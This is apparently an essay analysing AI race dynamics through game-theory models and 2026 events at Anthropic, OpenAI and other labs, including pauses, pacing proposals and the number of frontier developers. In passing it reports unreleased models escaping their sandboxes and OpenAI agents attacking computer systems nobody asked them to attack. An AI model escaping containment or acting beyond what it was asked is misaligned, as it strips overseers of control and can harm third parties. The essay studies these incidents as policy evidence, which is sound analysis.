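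This can happen even without a rival. Suppose a single developer inherits safety knowledge *S* and chooses a capability level *C*. The world survives with probability exp(−*C*/*S*). If it survives, the developer gets *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of carrying on without the AI. The developer does best by choosing *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if that is negative.

With *k* fixed at 1, the developer builds nothing when *S* is 1, and survival is certain. When *S* rises to 2, the developer chooses *C* = 1 and the chance of survival falls to 61 percent. At *S* = 4, it chooses *C* = 3 and the chance falls to 47 percent. In this example, safety research lowers the chance of survival because it makes a dangerous project worth attempting.

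This result depends on each additional unit of capability being worth as much to the developer as the last. If capability beyond *C* = 3 has no value, raising *S* to 12 brings survival back up to 78 percent, because the developer has no reason to add more capability. Compensation should therefore be strongest when developers still expect large gains from each advance, as they probably will when transformative AI arrives.

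With several competitors, the effect may be smaller. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. In the baseline, they devote half of it to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is again 75 percent. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs didn't react, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But in the model the labs respond by raising capability research to 61 percent of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. Better safety tools are therefore still worth developing, although this is a reason to expect less from them.

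*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) shows that cheaper computing power can also either raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more of it. A subsidy for AI chips could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous.

### Why wanting to survive may not be enough

The table above assumes *e* = 1, which means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Few developers would say this describes them. If a disaster would kill them, they should much prefer to lose the race, so *e* should be close to zero. With *e* = 0.2 and µ = 1.5, five teams with no information choose complete safety. The risk falls from 0.75 to 0.31 with private information, and to 0.28 with public information.

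The original model therefore includes a developer's interest in surviving only indirectly, through the enmity parameter, and the most alarming results assume that this interest is weak. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar point about two countries. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, so *W*, the winner's advantage, corresponds to enmity. If *W* is small, a country has little reason to accept the danger of racing, and the paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

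*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the loss from a catastrophe appears identically in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying, and its size has no effect on the decision. But the term cancels only if it is the same whether the player waits or deploys. If a developer can lower the chance of catastrophe by waiting, as it can by choosing a higher *s* in the 2013 model, the potential loss still affects its decision.

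A less extreme version of the argument is more convincing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though the expected value of reaching artificial general intelligence has become negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Dropping out protects a firm only to the extent that it makes the whole race safer, which may be very little when there are many firms.

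Gan calculates how much of the pressure comes from each source. The measure is how much danger one more month of delay must remove before labs will accept it, in hundredths of cumulative hazard, which are close to percentage points of risk when the risk is small. Labs under a common rule accept the month if it removes 0.25, while a racing lab requires about 8.3. Of this, 0.25 is the ordinary cost of waiting for its money, 0.5 arises because the lab ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the other two labs, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the fear of losing commercial leadership.

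In this calculation, the racing labs get from automated coding to AI that beats top experts in 18 months, as in the AI Futures Project example. Under the common rule that is best for them, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 6 percent. However, Gan sets the strength of the commercial contest so that labs put half their computing power into capability research. The model therefore shows what could make labs race that fast, but it doesn't predict that they will. The results also depend on the assumed risk at full speed. If that risk is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and the contest accounts for less of the difference.

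The 2013 model has no regulator, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of a rule. In Gan's model, the effect on risk depends heavily on the kind of rule. Requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5, lowers the risk only to 54 percent, because the labs put all the rest into capability research. If one lab alone slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals cut capability research from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when every lab is held to that pace. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where competitors slow down in response to a firm that can credibly commit to caution. Gan finds that rivals may instead speed up in response to a small slowdown when the prize is small compared with the rest of a lab's value.

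Gan also finds that the labs would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each would fully share the danger that its research increased. In the 2013 model, by contrast, public information lets teams know how strong their rivals are but not use their rivals' work. Actual releases come late and leave out private research, so some of the incentive to race would remain.

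### When the race has more than one round

In the 2013 model, each team chooses once and the first AI ends the race. There is no later stage to compare with the first, so the model can't show that risk peaks early. Teams also have no chance to respond to each other's restraint.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast their capability grows at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any moment, but only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

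Suppose α is 2, β is 1, *g* is 0.5 and the hazard is constant whenever capability is above the threshold. If that hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5, two firms that start level at the threshold can't keep each other to a safe pace, because either would earn more by racing. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α = 1, a safe pace is an equilibrium, but it is not an equilibrium for both firms to race at full speed whatever happens. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

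Profit-seeking firms can therefore restrain each other without a government if they are in enough danger. Better safeguards could then lead to another form of risk compensation, because lowering the hazard from 0.6 to 0.4 would remove the fear that had made restraint possible. Faster progress on the threshold itself makes restraint easier. With *g* at 0.9, the two cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm gives up less by keeping to the safe pace.

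The case for openness also looks stronger than it did in 2013. Knowing a rival's position can tempt a team to cut corners when it chooses only once, but over many rounds that knowledge also lets a firm check that its restraint isn't being exploited. If firms can hide new models before deploying them, one can build a lead before the other notices, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) treats a decision to stop as irreversible and finds that poor monitoring leads to a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out hoping the other will stop first.

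Experiments partly test how people behave in such races. In the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses language models as players, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. The unsafe choice always earns more in the current round, but it adds to the risk of a setback that only the eventual winner, or tied winners, will face. When people played a similar race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), they responded to their opponent's previous choice, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This agrees with the theoretical result that weaker teams take more risk. However, a setback in a game is a poor substitute for a catastrophe that kills the player, so the experiment provides little evidence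 about how far fear would restrain a real developer.

The 2013 model also leaves out learning. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) considers states that may deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up with time and research, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. Neither model lets developers learn from accidents or near misses.

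In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger can change over time and may peak early. If the firms start level with the threshold and race forever, capability pulls further ahead of safety and the danger never falls. If capability starts somewhat above the threshold, the leader may race a little longer and then pause while its rival and the safety work catch up, so the danger rises for a while before falling to zero. But if safety starts far behind, the leader never pauses, because it would lose too much by waiting.

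## When the race is most intense

The race models described so far take the strength of competition as an input, so we can't use them to predict whether competition will be strongest when transformative AI arrives or later, during the push to superintelligence. We can still use them to identify the conditions that competition depends on. Some of these conditions changed during 2026, when AI began to do much more of the work of AI research and senior people at two leading companies called for the whole industry to slow down.

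### What would raise or lower the pressure

Nobody has measured how race pressure changes as AI approaches superintelligence. The following is inference from the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, applied to situations they did not study.

Enmity, *e*, compares what a team loses when a rival wins with what it loses in a disaster. If *V* is the value of its own success, *L* the value of a rival's success and *D* the value of a disaster, then

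*e* = (*V* − *L*)/(*V* − *D*).

The table applies the model's result for public capabilities, in which the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, to invented values.

| Case | Own success | Rival's success | Disaster | Enmity | Lead | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0% |
| Larger prize | 400 | 80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 75% |
| Larger prize, worse disaster | 400 | 80 | −300 | 0.46 | 0.2 | 56% |
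| Larger prize, wider lead | 400 | 80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 25% |
| More hostile rival | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 75% |

The value of winning probably grows over time. The first transformative systems could make a company very rich, but superintelligence might also give a state a lasting military advantage. In the table, increasing the value of winning from 100 to 400 raises the leader's chance of disaster from zero to 75 percent.

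Governments could have the same effect by making defeat look worse. Officials may regard an adversary's success as almost as bad as a disaster, and they can fund a laggard's efforts to catch up, which shrinks the lead. But a government can also hold its own companies to a common pace, which no company can do to its competitors.

Visible danger should reduce the pressure, but the model represents this poorly because it assumes that teams already know how risky it is to cut corners. A developer in the model cannot learn this from an accident. The closest equivalent is a team deciding that disaster would be worse than it had thought. In the example, this offsets only part of the effect of the larger prize. An agreement to share the benefits could offset more. If it raised the value of losing the race from 80 to 320, enmity would return to 0.2 even with the larger prize.

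Leads are harder to predict. In the 2013 model, if µ is the spread of capabilities, the average gap between the two best of *n* teams is µ/(*n* + 1), so doubling the spread doubles the expected lead. AI that speeds up AI research might widen the spread even if the gap between companies stays the same in months. With a three-month lead, the leader's systems are about 19 percent more capable than the runner-up's if capability doubles every year, but 2.8 times as capable if it doubles every two months.

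This depends on whether the feedback from AI improving itself is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more computing power, which Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought calls the key question. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labor, which adds to total research effort, which produces more capable AI. He takes METR's study of Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until superintelligence.

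If leads compound in this way, companies have most reason to hurry just before the compounding starts, because a few weeks could then decide who wins. Afterwards the leader can be more cautious, as long as others can't copy or steal its methods. This seems to be the best argument for the premise that rivalry is fiercest when transformative AI arrives. If the feedback is weak, rivals will stay close while the prize keeps growing, and the pressure could keep rising until superintelligence arrives.

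### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its best-known safety commitment from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and gave competition as a main reason. The policy, first published in September 2023, specified the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before reaching that level.

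In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund explain the reasoning as a collective action problem, because the danger depends on what every frontier developer does. If Anthropic stopped and the others carried on, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In the 2023 story by Karnofsky, who led the development of the new policy, managers give much the same answer whenever a colleague suggests a precaution.

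Competition was one of several reasons. Anthropic (2026) also found that its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Government action had been slower than the company hoped. Some safeguards were beyond any single company. The research organization RAND described the highest level of security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, as "currently not possible". A company without rivals would face the same security problem, but it could wait for a solution.

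The old promise was also weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards that it could relax if others did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The clear-lead condition is close to what the 2013 model predicts.

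Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost was comparable, to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to publish nonbinding safety goals.

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively, because a public promise had made it embarrassing to deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They became more positive partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would have triggered burdensome requirements.

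Williams and Freund still worry that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks could use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding any transparency. They also think that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic must, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

### OpenAI stops training twice

In August, OpenAI paused frontier training, a step Anthropic had decided not to promise. According to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, OpenAI did so and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, reported that the company was also slowing the release of new models because of security and alignment concerns.

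The September pause followed a separate incident, in which an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment on September 20. OpenAI's incident report links the escape to the decision to stop training its most powerful models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

Between the two incidents, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement could be difficult. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company with such a shortage loses less by pausing, since it can use at least some of the freed computing power to serve customers. Even so, Altman and OpenAI's president,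 Greg Brockman, later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" (quoted in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, a 2026 article from The Rupture Brief).

Both pauses are evidence that visible danger can temporarily outweigh competition. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm keeps to a safe pace because it expects the other to do the same. But OpenAI first stopped before Altman raised the idea of a joint pause, so it was probably motivated more by fear of its own systems than by trust in its competitors. The drawback of this kind of restraint is that it begins only after something has gone wrong.

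### Calls for a slower pace

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Amodei's first reason, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a group of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought more capable agents could cause catastrophic damage if they did the same.

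Amodei says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from models that weak. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, an analogy similar to Karnofsky's lab mice problem. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a month of delay is worth more now than it was three years ago. Delay might be even more valuable with later systems, unless they are too dangerous to study.

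He proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and has since begun working with some evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged similar arrangements across the industry.

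Evaluators could make it possible to check a company's later promise to slow down, though they don't slow it down themselves. Anthropic published figures on its computing power, oversight and use of AI in research, and said it would expect them to change if companies coordinated their pace. This suggests that competition affects how Anthropic allocates its resources now.

### OpenAI's loss data and the proposed limits

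An agreed pace requires a way to measure each company's progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

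OpenAI measures this on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief reports that the figure fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki acknowledged that the data gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but takes less than five months at the later one, which leaves little time to negotiate an agreement.

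The sevenfold figure may exaggerate how much the pace of research has changed. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In a newsletter analysis, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. If OpenAI was catching up, the earlier slope is a poor baseline for the industry, and the later slope may not last.

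Pachocki suggested that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross the first limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and further limits would follow. He expects new transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Each limit would test again whether competitors can hold back, so the plan suits a world in which race pressure returns repeatedly rather than peaking once.

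Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out a problem with comparing companies' models by loss per token. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to correct and that they had not made a specific proposal. Each company still has an interest in a measure that makes its own models look further from the limit.

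Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss curve. But his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) identified three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, including that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would stop the weaker model first. These figures come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post.

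The measure is also easy to manipulate. A company could adjust training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. If a rule limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practices, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

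In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman raised a more basic objection to limits on models. A company waiting at the limit continues its research and can use the better methods it finds as soon as it resumes. This could cause the kind of sudden jump that Cotton-Barratt considers especially hard to manage. Stein-Perlman prefers limits on computing power or compulsory delays before deployment.

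Neither Pachocki nor Altman and Brockman named an outside body to check compliance, according to The Rupture Brief, while Kaplan proposed evaluators inside the companies. This difference matters a great deal in the models where firms choose repeatedly. OpenAI's decision to publish its data and Anthropic's reply are small steps toward the openness recommended on the basis of those models.

### A six-week delay

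*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 24, 2026) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

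Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would cost a company revenue, but it wouldn't necessarily slow the race, because a model too dangerous to sell can still speed up research on its successor. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve weight security and alignment. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve future models. That wait is much shorter than the nine months in the AI Futures Project's proposal. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the wait a small first step.

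According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay runs from November to January and was not a response to an incident. This makes it different from OpenAI's pauses. Roger Dearnaley commented on the post that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety.

Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial sacrifice because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's progress had accelerated as much as OpenAI's loss data suggest, six weeks would now bring about as much progress as ten months did at the earlier rate. A voluntary delay of the same length therefore gives up more progress as AI speeds up its own development.

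In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts a month of delay only if the delay removes about 0.083 of cumulative hazard, so a six-week delay would have to remove about 0.11 or 0.12. Anthropic may have expected a reduction that large, but commercial competition may also be weaker than Gan assumed, or the company may benefit in other ways from appearing responsible. Lotz notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when its reputation and growth were both under close scrutiny.

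The media scholar Dave Karpf objects that the company in the lead should not set the pace. His concern about conflicts of interest is reasonable, because a common limit can protect a leader from being overtaken, and the leader will know best which rules it can tolerate. But in the 2013 model, the leader has the most room to be careful, while a team that is behind has the strongest reason to cut corners. It makes sense to ask the leader to slow down first, but this doesn't give it a right to choose the rules for everyone else.

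Amodei acknowledges a related problem with Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy, in which good safety practices attract staff and customers and push competitors to adopt them. The strategy works best for a company in the lead, but staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race toward both superintelligence and better safety. He considers this a bad exchange because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far from adequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in first place.

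### The race with China

Even an agreement among all the American companies would leave out China. Amodei estimates that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The six-week delay uses up roughly a ninth to a quarter of such a lead. He said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a delay that long would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too.

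Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, makes this criticism for the AI Futures Project. He thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, and so probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

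Amodei describes halting AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants coordination with China but also controls on exports of advanced chips, which could lengthen the American lead and so allow more time for safety. The controls could also make China see the race as more hostile. In the 2013 model, export controls increase the lead, ∆, but may also increase hostility, *e*, and the leader becomes safer only if ∆ rises by a larger proportion.

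After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary, and that the Chinese account said AI should remain under human control. Trump gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

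An incident channel could help prevent a misunderstanding, and regular talks might eventually make each side less afraid of the other's success. But neither country has agreed to train models more slowly, so the talks haven't yet done much to change the incentives that Anthropic and OpenAI describe.

### Easing pressure or restraint that cannot last

Amodei describes the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", which is close to the early-peak claim. Events in 2026 give some support to the idea that pressure can ease as danger becomes visible. OpenAI stopped training twice, and OpenAI and Anthropic both published data that helps their rivals. Anthropic had argued in February that acting alone could make the world less safe by letting others get ahead, but in November it accepted a delay before any accident had forced one.

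But the delays last for weeks, and the people asking for more time want a year or longer. Both companies ask for common rules because they don't expect to be able to slow down much further alone. Most of the evidence for their restraint comes from their own statements, often in essays that recommend rules for competitors. A frightened developer now seems willing to lose more time to its competitors than before, but so far neither company has shown that it would give up its place in the race.

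Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint and racing are both stable within a certain range of danger. The leading American companies may now be in that range, and if so, an agreement with outside checks could make a large difference. The agreement might not last if the prize kept growing or a lead began to make it easier to get further ahead. An agreement about systems roughly as able as human researchers would come under much more strain if one company thought it was a few weeks from superintelligence.

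Anthropic's delay is due to end in January, and Amodei has said the company will extend it if necessary. If Anthropic extended it while a competitor moved ahead, that would be much stronger evidence than the six weeks of delay have been that danger can lead a company to hold back despite race pressure.

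## Whether the number of leading developers shrinks or grows

A six-week delay hurts a company more when several rivals are close behind it than when only one is. Adding teams also lowers safety in most versions of the 2013 race model. A shrinking field should therefore relieve some of the pressure, but it isn't obvious that the field is shrinking. Although building the best model gets more expensive every year, matching last year's best gets cheaper.

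### How many developers are near the front

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability score. By mid-June 2026, at least nine developers had a model that scored higher than o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Five were American (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and four were Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai). All but DeepSeek and xAI also had a model that scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. DeepSeek and xAI were therefore between ten and fourteen months behind the lead, and the other seven were within about ten months of it.

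Fewer developers were at the very front. OpenAI's best released model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's 161.0, with Google third at 155.1. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so Google's six-point gap equals about five months of progress. The margins of error are several points wide, so Google may have been closer than that.

People who compare answers side by side see smaller differences. In March, Stanford HAI (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 22 points of each other in chess-style ratings. With that gap, people would prefer the first-placed developer's answer to the fourth's about 53 percent of the time.

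GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in 2023. Since then the lead has changed 17 times, and the median leader has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. That count overstates turnover between companies because it includes models replaced by their own successors, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.4 Pro. Still, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) saw "no consolidation of the race in 2025".

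### The cost of staying in front

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power used to train a frontier language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Better chips offset some of this growth, but training costs still grow about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that spends $100 million on a training run now would need about $1.2 billion for one in two years and over $4 billion in three.

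Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Few companies can raise that much money. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Ownership of the hardware is also becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use, so a company can become a leading developer by renting it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates for December 2025, in millions of Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent.

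| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI had less than three times as much as the fifth developer on the list, so the field doesn't look about to shrink to a single developer. Developers outside the top five are much further behind. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two prominent Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. SpaceX, one of the five, has begun renting some of its capacity to two of the others, Anthropic and Google.

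New companies start far behind the leading developers. In October, the best models from the well-known startup Thinking Machines Lab scored 25 and 26 on an index where the top five entries scored between 54 and 58. After considering the obstacles such challengers face, the forecasting company FutureSearch substantially pushed back its estimates of when they might catch up.

A leader can also use its own AI for research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that by October 2026, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. This measures how much the researchers use the agents, not how much faster they work. If the agents are effective, the company with the best model and the most chips gets the most help from them.

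### How followers keep up

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power can make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, or training on the leader's outputs.

Smaller companies probably have no advantage in invention. Researchers need a lot of computing power to test whether an idea works at scale, and the richest companies can pay the most for talent. Having fewer resources does push smaller companies toward efficient designs, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has produced some good ones.

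Rivals can copy a leading developer's advances quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But a rival that learned a new method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it. The leader would keep advancing in the meantime, and it can also copy the rival.

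Followers seem to gain most from distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1 scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of training, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs severalfold across a broad range of tasks, but less than tenfold.

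A follower can only distill a model it can use, so if leaders keep their strongest models internal, they deny followers the most useful of these methods.

So far, followers have repeatedly caught up with one generation of models as the leaders moved to the next. On a composite of four benchmarks compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o, with 94.1 against 95.5.

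Some developers then publish their models' weights, which saves everyone else the cost of training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban and decided against it. It also describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

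The number of developers at the frontier could fall while the number able to reach any given level of capability keeps rising. If the first transformative systems are dangerous, the second number matters too, because it determines how many groups will soon be able to build one.

### A lag in months and a gap in capability

In an invented example, a leader and a rival each gain 2 points of capability a month, and the rival trails by six months, or 12 points. Then AI takes over much of the leader's research, and the leader starts to gain 4 points a month.

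Suppose the rival makes every advance six months after the leader. When the leader's speed doubles, the rival continues at the old speed for another six months, and the gap grows from 12 points to 24. The rival is still six months behind, but the leader now makes twice as much progress in that time.

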